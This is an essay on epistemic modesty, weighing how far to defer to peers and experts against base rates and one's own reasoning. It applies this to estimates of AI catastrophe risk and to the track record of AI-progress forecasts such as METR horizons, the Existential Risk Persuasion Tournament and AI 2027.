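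## Epistemic modesty: how far to defer to experts and peers

A homeowner who wants to know how long her new kitchen will take can ask her neighbours how long theirs took, or how long they think hers will take. People might call either one taking the outside view, since both set her own plan aside, but they give her different kinds of evidence. The time their kitchens took gives her a base rate from similar renovations, while their estimates for hers are opinions she can consider alongside her own.

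Base rates and other people's opinions can lead to opposite answers, as they did for Kahneman's curriculum team, whose members all expected to finish far sooner than earlier teams had. So a person can trust either one and ignore the other without contradiction.

Epistemic modesty is the view that a person's beliefs should follow the balance of opinion among peers and experts, with no special weight given to their own opinion. A base rate can support this view, as when taw treated past disputes between contrarians and mainstream scientists as a reference class. But that base rate is how often each side was right, not how often the thing they were arguing about happens.

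The standard defence of modesty combines the two from the start. Gregory Lewis, in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), imagines a mother who plans to make easy money by day trading, beginning with a bet that Google's share price will fall. Her child could try to dissuade her without discussing Google at all, by pointing out that:

- she would be betting against hedge funds with more data, better computers and relevant training;
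- research suggests that most day traders don't make much money;
- the rest of the family thinks it's a really bad idea.

Lewis counts all of these as modesty, because each is a way of estimating how likely the mother is to be right from a population she belongs to. The family's objection is an appeal to other believers. The research on day traders, however, gives a base rate of events, which someone could use even if they cared nothing for anyone's opinion.

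The two are easy to confuse here because a trade is a bet that the trader is right and the market is wrong. A record of traders' profits is therefore also a record of how well people like her judge shares. For most questions, a record of outcomes doesn't also measure people's judgment. If the neighbours' kitchen projects all ran late, we learn a lot about kitchen projects but very little about how well the neighbours judge them.

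### Meeting in the middle

Lewis defends a strong form of modesty. He argues that in virtually all cases, people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of an epistemic peer, meaning someone as likely as they are to be right about the question.

Lewis's main example is a disagreement between two peers, Adam and Beatrice, over whether a tree is an oak. They tell each other all their reasons, and afterwards Adam still puts the chance at 0.8 and Beatrice at 0.4. Oliver, who knows nothing about the tree, hears both numbers and knows that the two are equally reliable. He has no reason to favour either, so he should say 0.6. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally reliable, and Lewis concludes that they should say 0.6 too, because the right answer shouldn't depend on which of the two brains a person has.

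Oliver can reduce his average error by splitting the difference. Suppose that one of the two has read the evidence perfectly, and that it is equally likely to be Adam or Beatrice. If error is the squared distance from the right number, always siding with Adam gives an error of 0 half the time and 0.16 the other half, or 0.08 on average. Saying 0.6 gives an error of 0.04 every time, so if Adam and Beatrice had the same argument about 10,000 trees, Oliver's total error would be about half as large.

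Adam might object that he has looked at the leaves, and that Oliver's method ignores this evidence. Lewis replies that Adam's 0.8 already takes the leaves into account. If Adam moves to 0.6, halfway between his estimate and Beatrice's, and then back up to 0.7 because the leaves look so much like oak leaves, he counts them twice and in effect gives his own opinion three times the weight of hers.

Lewis concedes in a footnote that averaging is only an approximation. He borrows an example from Hal Finney, a software developer, in which two people each see one of two coins. Each sees heads, and so reports a 1/2 chance that both coins are heads. Anyone who had seen tails would have reported zero, so the two reports together prove that this is the case. The probability should therefore be 1, but averaging the reports gives 1/2.

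Something similar happens whenever people have different evidence. Suppose the tree had a 50% chance of being an oak before anyone looked, and Adam and Beatrice then examined unrelated features of it. They should combine their estimates by multiplying their odds. Adam's 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1 and Beatrice's 0.4 is odds of 2 to 3, so the product is 8 to 3, or a probability of 0.73. Two people who had each independently reached 0.7 should end up at about 0.84, higher than either estimate. Multiplying odds treats both people equally, as averaging does, but gives a different answer. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should still average their estimates if they hear only each other's numbers, but averaging is roughly right only if they probably have much the same evidence.

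If one person is more reliable than the other, the compromise between their views should be closer to the more reliable person's. Lewis compares a layperson's brain to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, since anyone who can read the clock learns effectively nothing more from the sundial.

Few experts are so much more accurate than everyone else that other opinions can be ignored for that reason alone. When errors are independent, the most accurate average weights each person's opinion by one over the variance of their errors. An expert whose typical error is a third of a layperson's then gets nine times the weight, and the layperson's opinion still counts for a tenth of the result. But laypeople get many of their facts from experts, so they share some of the experts' mistakes. If the correlation between their errors in this example is one third, the best weight for the layperson's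 opinion falls to zero, even though the expert is only moderately more accurate.

### What a crowd adds

Lewis extends the argument from two people to many by comparing brains to cheap thermometers, which give a better reading when several are averaged. If each of *n* people typically errs by σ, and their errors are independent, the average typically errs by σ/√*n*. Averaging ten people's estimates cuts the typical error to about a third of one person's, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth. This is why the average guess at the number of sweets in a jar is usually closer than nearly all the individual guesses.

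The result depends heavily on independence. Say that any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same mistake. The variance of the sum of their errors is *n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ², and dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

As the crowd grows, this approaches ρσ² but never falls below it. The table shows the typical error of the average as a percentage of one person's typical error.

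| People | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 32% | 44% | 74% |
| 100 | 10% | 33% | 71% |
| Limit for a very large crowd | 0% | 32% | 71% |

If the correlation between people's errors is only 0.1, a crowd of any size can do no better than ten independent people, and if the correlation is 0.5, it can do no better than two.

This creates a problem for the claim that one's own view should never count for more than one peer's. If a huge crowd of peers has errors with a correlation of 0.5 with one another, and one more peer has errors unrelated to theirs, the best weighted average gives that one peer a third of the total weight. That peer could be oneself, but many people who believe they think independently have read the same books as everyone else and so don't qualify for the extra weight.

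### Where philosophers stand

Lewis draws on a debate among philosophers about peer disagreement. In 2007, Adam Elga and David Christensen each defended a version of the "equal weight" view, that a person should give a peer's opinion as much weight as her own. In Christensen's best-known example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill, and one calculates that each share is $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen argued that both should become much less confident. He also argued that people deciding how far to trust someone who disagrees with them should not rely on the reasoning in dispute. Otherwise anyone could dismiss a peer by saying that the peer got the answer wrong.

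Elga's version leaves more room for disagreement than it first seems to. He considered two people who disagree about abortion. They probably also disagree about many related moral and factual questions, so each considers the other a poor judge of the subject even apart from their disagreement about abortion. Because neither sees the other as a peer, the equal weight view does not require them to compromise. Arguments about AI are often like this. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years and someone who thinks language models are a dead end disagree about so much that neither may count the other as a peer.

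Thomas Kelly, the best-known opponent of equal weight, argued that the original evidence still matters after people discover that they disagree. Suppose the evidence about the tree supports 0.4, and Beatrice judged it correctly while Adam misread it. According to the equal weight view, both should still move to 0.6, and both are equally reasonable once they do. Kelly later argued that people should consider both the evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees, so Beatrice should move less than Adam. This is an attractive account of good reasoning, but Adam also thinks he judged the evidence correctly, and Kelly's view gives him no way of finding out that he didn't.

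Critics also say that modesty defeats itself. Lewis admits that very few people endorse modesty as strong as his, and that conciliatory views are in the minority among both epistemologists and his more intelligent friends, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and stop being modest. Lewis suggests that these opponents may be defending a person's right to stand firm, without claiming that standing firm makes anyone more accurate. He grants that this reply only partly helps, since a modest person should also be modest about whether accuracy is all that matters. He adds that many theories, including milder forms of deference, run into trouble when applied to themselves, and he settles for being modest about everything except modesty.

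Elga reached a similar position in 2010, comparing it to a consumer magazine that also rates consumer magazines. Such a magazine cannot coherently tell readers to follow a rival's ratings over its own. Lewis himself says the exemption is inelegant. But the objection shows only that modesty is awkward to believe, not that people who defer are less accurate about oak trees or share prices.

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, proposed a milder view in a 2013 essay, "Common sense as a prior". He recommended starting from what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had the same evidence, and departing from it only for good reasons. Finney went further by taking the majority opinion of humanity in general as his default, but he too allowed people to depart from it for convincing reasons. Both treated other people's opinions as a starting point, whereas in Lewis's version those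 opinions determine nearly the whole answer.

Beckstead's condition that the trustworthy people should have one's own evidence matters because someone may know something that the experts don't. Lewis says that a person with a new argument should forecast what experts would think after hearing it, and believe that. The obvious way to test the forecast is to show experts the argument. He passes on a suggestion that a contrarian and a sceptic should hire an expert to read the contrarian's case. If the expert's opinion moves substantially towards the contrarian's, the sceptic pays the fee. Otherwise, the contrarian does.

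### When institutions fail

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is the main case against modesty. He argues that whether to defer to an institution depends on how it works, and contrasts the stock market with the Bank of Japan.

He defers completely to the stock market. Anyone who notices that a large company's shares are too cheap can make money by buying them, and the buying raises the price. Thousands of clever, well-equipped people are looking for such errors, so an amateur who thinks he has found one should assume he is mistaken.

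The Bank of Japan has no such mechanism. Yudkowsky thought it was badly damaging the economy by creating too little money. A friend asked how he could know this, since he wasn't an economist and the bank's leaders were professionals. He answered that outsiders who spotted the error couldn't correct it, and couldn't profit from it because share prices already reflected the bad policy. The governors could correct it, but they earned no bonus if the economy grew. So an enormous mistake could persist without anybody passing up an easy profit. Less than a month later, the bank began creating money on a huge scale under a new governor. Yudkowsky reports that real economic growth then reached 2.3%, whereas the previous trend had been downwards.

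He calls the example cherry-picked, and one growth figure from just after a change of policy is weak evidence of what caused the growth. A bigger problem is that he hadn't worked out the right policy himself. He had read economists' blogs, especially Scott Sumner's, and trusted writers whose predictions he had seen come true. He later found that Nobel laureates had criticised the bank too. So he was also deferring, but to economists outside the bank. A modest person who looked beyond the bank's board might have come to agree with him.

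Lewis accepts that institutions fail but doubts that this helps outsiders much. He asks anyone who dismisses a group of experts, "How are you better?" If ideology distorts professional economics, it probably also distorts amateur economics, and the professionals still know more. Drug companies want favourable results whether or not a drug works, but favourable results are easier to get for a drug that does. Yudkowsky's analysis is therefore a good reason to trust some institutions less, but it gives people a reason to trust themselves more only if they can avoid the same mistakes or, as Yudkowsky did over Japan, find someone else who has.

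### Choosing the experts

A rule of deference also needs a way to choose whom to defer to. Yudkowsky once asked a man who defended deferring to the average person why he did not believe in God, as most people do. The man simply refused to. Yudkowsky's point was that if someone may reject the majority view about God, he has some choice about when to defer, and modesty was supposed to remove that choice. A believer could count only priests as experts by the same reasoning that lets an atheist count only leading scientists.

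Lewis applies his method to the question of whether God exists, and arrives at a probability of about 10%. He gives little weight to the majority of humanity, because most people did not reach their belief independently. He also discounts the theism of most philosophers of religion, because believers are more likely to choose that career. He relies more on a tendency for intelligent and well-informed people to be atheists, but doesn't go closer to zero because some very impressive thinkers are religious. Each of these adjustments is reasonable, but the answer depends on them, and Lewis admits that they leave plenty of room to fudge the result.

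Lewis gives a harder example. Someone in the early 1940s might have wondered whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones were coming. Experts on explosives would generally have said no, and the physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes. To recognize that this was a question about physics, one already had to know something about the answer. Lewis suggests checking whether explosives experts who talked to the physicists changed their minds, and whether any physicists changed theirs. He also suggests looking at what a third party with access to both groups decided, such as the governments that paid for the research. These checks are useful, but they require a modest person to do a fair amount of investigation.

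Yudkowsky suspects that people often settle the matter by status. His *Hero Licensing* (2017) is an invented conversation set in 2010, when he was beginning a Harry Potter story meant to teach readers to think better. A character, Pat Modesto, asks what the outside view implies about the project. Pat reasons that the main website has about 500,000 Harry Potter stories, of which perhaps 5,000 are serious competition. If Yudkowsky can get into the top tenth of those, he has a 1 in 500 chance of writing the best one, or about 1 in 1,000 after allowing for other sites. Yudkowsky's character puts his chance at 10%. He complains that Pat is demanding to see his "hero license", proof that he already has enough standing to attempt something ambitious.

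The story did become the most reviewed of the 500,000. This is weak evidence for the 10% estimate over Pat's 0.1%, because Yudkowsky wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when the story was already famous, and the 10% is what he thought his earlier self would have said. A writer whose story had failed would have had no reason to write the dialogue. Lewis thinks that people with a reputation for being good contrarians are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not, though he offers no count either. He advises them to keep investigating their ideas while betting on the consensus.

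The dialogue also confuses counting similar cases with deferring to other people's opinions. Pat's 1 in 1,000 comes from counting stories, and anyone could check or dispute the count without considering anyone's status. The count's obvious weakness is that it ignores almost everything about this particular story, which is an objection to the reference class. Pat defers to other people's opinions only when asking whether Yudkowsky has shown his plot to the leading writers of such stories or learned which awards matter. The charge of status-worship is more plausible there, since fame is much easier to see than good judgment. Even so, those writers might have given him useful advice.

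### Letting the arguments back in

People can take a middle position between deferring completely and relying on themselves by judging the arguments partly to decide whom to trust. Suppose a woman wants to know whether a sleeping pill works and has chosen two equally well-qualified advisers, Geoff and Hilda. If she had known that Geoff used homeopathic arguments about other medicines, strict modesty would have let her exclude him. But if he uses one for the first time about this pill, Christensen's principle seems to require her to go on trusting him as much as Hilda, because his argument about the pill is what they disagree about. It is hard to see why the same kind of bad argument should count against him in one case and not in the other.

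One worry is that she is now favouring her own opinion just because it's hers. Defenders of the middle position answer that she is demoting Geoff because homeopathy doesn't work, not because she believes it doesn't. If she were wrong about homeopathy, she would agree that she shouldn't have demoted him.

That answer is logically sound but has limited practical use. Someone who thinks that imports make a country poorer could use it to dismiss nearly every trade economist. The position is safer when people can name the fault without knowing which conclusion it will favour. GiveWell does something like this with research on health programmes. It first filters out studies with weak methods, then relies largely on what the remaining studies find.

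Yudkowsky's practice is closer to this than his attacks on modesty suggest. He once spent about two months writing a script to teach people to ignore sunk costs, against the advice of his colleague Anna Salamon, who wanted to try improvising a lesson first. The script failed badly. He concluded that her judgment about when to trust his reasoning was at least as good as his own, and became much more hesitant to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons. He deferred because he had seen the result of ignoring her advice, even though she was one colleague rather than a majority or an official expert, and he thinks outsiders would have rated his record above hers.

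### Two numbers for one person

Modesty creates a difficulty of its own once people start acting on it. Lewis returns to the tree and supposes that Beatrice has modestly moved from 0.4 to 0.6 while Adam has stayed at 0.8. Charlie now arrives and privately thinks 0.4. The average of the three original opinions is

(0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 3 ≈ 0.53

but Charlie hears Beatrice's revised number, and so calculates

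(0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.6.

Adam's opinion has counted one and a half times, because half of Beatrice's 0.6 came from him.

When people average their own opinions with those already announced, the resulting distortion can grow as more people join. Suppose the first of a hundred people thinks and announces 0.8. The other 99 arrive one at a time, each privately thinking 0.4, and each announces the average of their private opinion and all the numbers announced so far. All 99 will announce exactly 0.6. The hundred private opinions average 0.404, but the announced ones average 0.602. A newcomer would see 99 people agreeing on 0.6 and take it for an overwhelming consensus, although none of them reached that number from the evidence.

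The remedy is to keep two numbers. An independent impression is what someone would believe from the arguments alone, and an all-things-considered view also takes into account what others think. Beatrice's independent impression is 0.4 and her all-things-considered view is 0.6. Lewis recommends acting on the all-things-considered view but usually publishing the independent impression, so that others can average people's views without counting anyone twice.

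The distinction also answers the complaint that if everyone were modest and only deferred, nobody would produce new evidence and the consensus could never improve. A researcher who keeps two numbers can spend years developing a theory while accepting that it is probably wrong. Lewis quotes Sumner, the economist Yudkowsky had relied on about Japan. Sumner thinks economists should reach their own conclusions, but that any economist who became dictator should adopt the policy the profession favours. Lewis worries that keeping the two numbers separate may be psychologically difficult, since people who do groundbreaking work may need to be overconfident to keep going.

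### Estimates of extinction from AI

Advice to defer to experts is little help when the possible experts disagree, as a January 2026 argument over Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% estimate of AI risk showed. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms objected that the blogger was more optimistic than the average expert, and vastly more optimistic than people he respects, such as Scott Alexander and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. A commenter replied that the median in a 2024 survey of thousands of AI experts was 5%, fairly close to 2.6%, and that expert forecasters put the risk below 1%. Harms answered that he had meant that factor-of-two difference, and agreed that forecasters were even more optimistic.

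Both the blogger and the commenter were appealing to what other people believe. Deferring to the surveyed experts would roughly double the blogger's estimate, deferring to the forecasters would cut it by more than half, and deferring to the people he respects would raise it many times over. Neither of the commenter's figures is recent, and a lot has changed in AI since 2024. The estimates also cover different things.

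| Whose estimate | Chance | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Expert forecasters, according to the commenter | Under 1% | Catastrophe from AI |
| Bentham's Bulldog | 2.6% | Misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, at any time until the very distant future |
| AI experts in the 2024 survey (median) | 5% | Catastrophe from AI |
| Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within about a century |
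| Yudkowsky, according to Harms's guess | About 99% | Existential catastrophe, if someone builds a strong superintelligence without breakthroughs in alignment |

These differences can reverse the comparison. Bentham's Bulldog separately puts the chance of catastrophe from people misusing AI at 8%. If the surveyed experts included misuse in their 5%, he is more pessimistic than the median expert, and Harms and the commenter were both wrong to treat him as more optimistic.

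Lewis discounted philosophers of religion because people who already believe in God are more likely to enter the field. Similarly, people who already worry about AI are more likely to become alignment researchers, so their high estimates are partly a result of selection. But AI researchers in general have reasons to think well of their own field, and many have never studied the arguments. A participant in the discussion of *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* thought it reasonable for people who won't evaluate the arguments themselves to defer to a rough consensus of people they trust, but pretty silly to defer to mainstream AI experts, because so many of them clearly weren't paying much attention.

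Lewis would ask what makes the people making that complaint better judges. They can fairly answer that they have spent longer on the question, but philosophers of religion have also spent longer on theirs. When experts disagree and nobody can tell which group has better access to the truth, he advises having little confidence in any answer, which is sensible but doesn't produce a number. If the forecasters give 1%, the surveyed experts 5% and a group of worried specialists 50%, the median is 5%, averaging the log odds gives about 7%, and the ordinary average is about 19%. Someone who wanted only to defer would still have to choose among these methods.

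People also see each other's estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, usually called "p(doom)". In 2026, critics of the term argued that these estimates influence one another. In their example, people guess the number of beans in a jar, and the first writes down 1,000. An expert who was about to write 5,000 sees this, decides that she is probably too high and writes 3,000. Her guess may well have improved, but the average of the two published guesses is 2,000 instead of 3,000.

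*In partial defence of p(doom)*, a reply whose author puts the risk at about 80%, concedes much of this. It accepts that the term encourages "outside-view cascades" and Keynesian beauty contests, in which people try to guess what others will guess. It also accepts that people may become unwilling to hold or share unusual beliefs once they can see what everyone around them thinks, though some of this would happen without explicit numbers. It defends the term because asking for a number quickly shows where people disagree and gives them a reason to discuss why.

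That is a fair use of the question, but the author also treats an answer below 1% as a sign that someone at an AI company probably doesn't know the arguments. By that test, the typical forecaster in the commenter's figures is uninformed. The typical forecaster may indeed be uninformed, but if everyone working on AI risk reads low numbers this way, people with low estimates will tend to raise them, keep quiet or leave. The remaining estimates will then be more correlated, so their agreement will be weaker evidence. Lewis had already complained in 2017 that effective altruists and rationalists, whose communities host much of this debate, defer far too much to a few leading figures.

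The same defence cites Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, as someone who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 50%. In 2024 Hinton said his own estimate of the existential threat was above 50%, but he thought 10 to 20% was more plausible after allowing for the opinions of people he knew. The lower number is what he believes overall, but the higher one is the right one to average with other people's estimates, because the lower one already includes other people's opinions.

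## What forecasting records show about each kind of reasoning

Nobody can yet check whether Hinton made his estimate of the existential threat more accurate by allowing for other people's opinions. But enough shorter-range forecasts about AI can now be checked to give a rough idea of how well some forecasting methods perform. If the evidence for counting similar cases also supports the other methods, then trends, deference and generic priors should all do fairly well. If it doesn't, each of those methods needs its own track record.

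### The Good Judgment Project's experiment

Garfinkel and Kokotajlo argued mainly about the evidence from Tetlock's forecasting tournaments. Between 2011 and 2015, Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, competed in four tournaments run by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. Each year the team's volunteers could choose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. Each tournament lasted about nine months, so the questions were about the coming weeks and months.

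The team randomly assigned volunteers to receive either up to an hour of training or none. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors on each possible outcome. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one.

| Tournament | Training | Trained forecasters | Untrained forecasters | Improvement in Brier score |
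|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | Probability | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 2011–12 | Scenarios | 113 | 152 | 11% |
| 2012–13 | Both | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | Both, plus politics | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | Both, plus politics | 131 | 102 | 7% |

That is a good result for an hour's work, but the absolute gain is modest. Cutting a score of 0.18 by 10% gives 0.162, about what the forecaster would have got by saying 71.5% instead of 70%.

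The 2011–12 results make it hard to use the experiment as evidence against inside views. The probability course taught people to use comparison classes (another name for reference classes) and base rates, along with averaging, statistical models and common biases. The scenario course taught them to question their assumptions, identify the main causes and think through the best and worst cases. This approach is much closer to an inside view, and the scenario course helped as much as the probability course did. The team then merged the two courses, so the later tournaments can't show which part of the training helped.

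Another result favours reference classes. When trained forecasters explained a forecast in the last tournament, they could tick a box to show which of ten principles they had used. They submitted 6,714 explanations. When the researchers analysed all ten principles together, using reference classes was the only one associated with significantly better accuracy. Following the advice about political reasoning, such as working out what the key players want, was not associated with better accuracy.

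This evidence is weaker than the randomised comparison, because forecasters chose which boxes to tick. The scores accounted for differences in question difficulty, but people who think of comparison classes may just be better forecasters. The team warned against concluding that the other principles played no role.

### How far the experiment reaches

Garfinkel took Tetlock's work to show that people who forecast complex social events often do very badly when they don't use outside views. He thought this gave some support to most items on Kokotajlo's list, but less as the questions and methods became less like those in the tournaments.

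Kokotajlo thought the evidence showed only that people sometimes take reference class forecasting less seriously than they should. He saw basically no evidence that dividing methods into "outside" and "inside" improves a forecast. He ranked four ways of making a forecast, with Tetlock's procedure, which starts from a base rate and adjusts it, first and pure intuition last. In between, he put intuitively averaging "outside" and "inside" methods, and intuitively averaging the same methods divided into any other two groups. He expected these two to do about equally well, since both make people think harder before they guess.

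The experiment fits each reading imperfectly. Besides reference classes, the training recommended averaging independent evidence, drawing on the wisdom of crowds and using historical data cautiously. The randomised result therefore supports a package that includes methods similar to deference and trend extrapolation, which is a little more than Kokotajlo allowed. But nobody tested the components separately, and the package also included advice to think about causes. The result doesn't support judging a claim less likely because it sounds strange.

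Some people report success with the broader category of methods. One reviewer of *Taboo "Outside View"* wrote that remembering to use what they call the outside view often makes their beliefs more accurate. They may well be right, but they gave no scored forecasts, so no one else can tell which of the methods was helping.

Kokotajlo seems to have the better case on the narrower question. Evidence about nine-month political questions is a reason to try counting similar cases elsewhere, but it can't show how well a graph of AI progress or an AI researcher's opinion predicts the next few years of AI.

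### METR's time horizons as a forecast

The graph, at least, now has a record. In August 2025, tdo (2025) reported METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*. The model had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The best 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

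The table shows what forecasters would have expected if they had started from GPT-5's 25 minutes and used one of the three doubling times ryan_greenblatt gave that August.

| Doubling time | Period it describes | Forecast for April 2026 | Forecast date for three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days | The longer record | 56 minutes | March 2027 |
| 185 days | 2024 | 62 minutes | January 2027 |
| 135 days | 2025 up to August | 87 minutes | August 2026 |
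| *Actual result* | | *3 hours* | *April 2026* |

All three forecasts were too slow, because the horizon had doubled about every 85 days. The 50% horizon also grew faster than expected. If it had doubled every seven months, the rate in METR's first paper, it would have reached about five and a half hours by May 2026. A cautious estimate for that month was 16 hours.

The extrapolations were still useful, because they correctly implied that the horizon would keep multiplying, and even the slowest missed the date by less than a year. Causal arguments did not do obviously better. Earlier in 2025, ryan_greenblatt saw fairly compelling reasons to expect very fast progress, partly because companies were greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning. He thought this might mean a 50% horizon of eight hours by August, about three and a half times what METR measured for GPT-5.

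Choosing which trend to extend was the hard part. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older rate. He often put his forecasts halfway between the two, and progress was faster than he predicted. Most people on a forecasting panel he joined that August expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026. That implies a doubling time of about 180 days, so they had in effect extended an older, slower trend.

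Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores would grow. Suppose a model's score on a test rises from 2% to 4% in six months. If scores keep rising by equal amounts, they will reach 12% two years later. If they keep rising by equal multiples, they will reach 64%. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that benchmark progress was closer to the second pattern, at least while scores were low. Forecasters using either pattern would say that they were extrapolating the trend.

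This record covers predictions of METR's own measurements, which may not track the work people care about. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the judgment tasks in METR's November 2026 update. Kinniment and colleagues say in the update's title that the relevant capabilities are "getting harder to measure", so the next few years of the trend may also be harder to score.

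### Superforecasters and AI experts

The largest test of deference comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology took part in 2022. The tournament had 172 questions, 38 of which have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

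| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

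Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters' forecasts were further from the actual result on every question. Someone who deferred to the experts would have been less surprised, but would still have thought the Olympiad result very unlikely.

The experts' lead is less decisive than it can look, because the four results weren't independent. Rapid improvement in language models helped to produce all of them. The experts' probabilities were 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters'. Someone who began with no idea which group understood AI better, and treated the results as independent yes-or-no questions, would multiply these ratios and get odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. If the four results together count as only one typical result, the odds fall to about 3 to 1.

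The climate questions are another reason for caution, because the experts were again more optimistic about technology, and this time their optimism made their forecasts worse.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air in a year | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

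The AI experts may have done better because they knew more about AI, or because experts generally expect rapid progress in the technologies they study and AI happened to be the field where progress was rapid. Four AI questions and two climate questions are too few to show which explanation is right. Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and the best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

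The choice of whom to follow mattered much more when the options included the general public. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical one at about the 3rd percentile. Finney's default of trusting humanity in general would have done badly here.

The tournament also supports Lewis's case for averaging. The median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between the middle of the field and the top sixth. But averaging can't remove an error that most people share. For example, the superforecasters as a group gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance.

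Two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, also did well. Individual forecasters did not beat either one. The median forecast was at best slightly better than assuming no change, and showed no advantage over extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes these results partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which are the easiest cases for such rules.

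### Company leaders and everyone else

Todd reviewed forecasts about the 18 months up to October 2026 and found a similar order. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, and they were off only slightly.

His own forecasts were more optimistic about AI progress than most. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025.

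The largest error Todd describes came from AI researchers. In December 2024 a survey asked over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%.

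This complicates the advice to follow AI experts. The experts in the tournament did better than the superforecasters on AI, but someone who deferred to the researchers in the survey would have been wrong by almost 28 years. Researchers' answers also change from one survey to the next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for AGI moved from 2061, in a survey published in 2018, to 2047 in one from 2023. It adds that it is unclear how much of this change reflects new evidence and how much reflects an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away.

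Todd's verdict on company leaders depends on how one scores a late success. He says that people would have done pretty well if they had taken a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18. A forecast that takes 18 months to come true is only a year late, but it took three times as long as the leader said. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) instead grades each prediction as a hit or a miss, and lists only one hit among the five that had settled by August 2026. The misses include:

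- Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025;
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025;
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

The site is anonymous, and it collects the loudest predictions, which are probably not typical. Its results are compatible with Todd's, because a forecaster can be wrong about nearly every deadline and still give a better idea of what is coming than someone who expects it decades later. The exact deadline matters to someone deciding whether to sell a house by December, but someone choosing a career may care more about the decade.

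Company leaders' forecasts may also have been closer because they had seen models that the public hadn't. If so, their record is a reason to trust people with inside information, but it is little evidence about whether to defer to a majority. Company leaders also benefit when investors expect rapid progress, and the same optimism would have made their forecasts much less accurate in a slow period.

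Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had already reached $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out too high.

### A detailed scenario against the trend

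The scenario *AI 2027* is an inside view in the original sense, because it describes step by step how AI might develop from 2025 through 2027. If Tetlock's evidence counts broadly against detailed causal forecasting, we would expect the scenario's predictions to have been inaccurate.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%, and judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on schedule. At 65% of the pace, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay this further, before accounting for any speedup from AI research automation.

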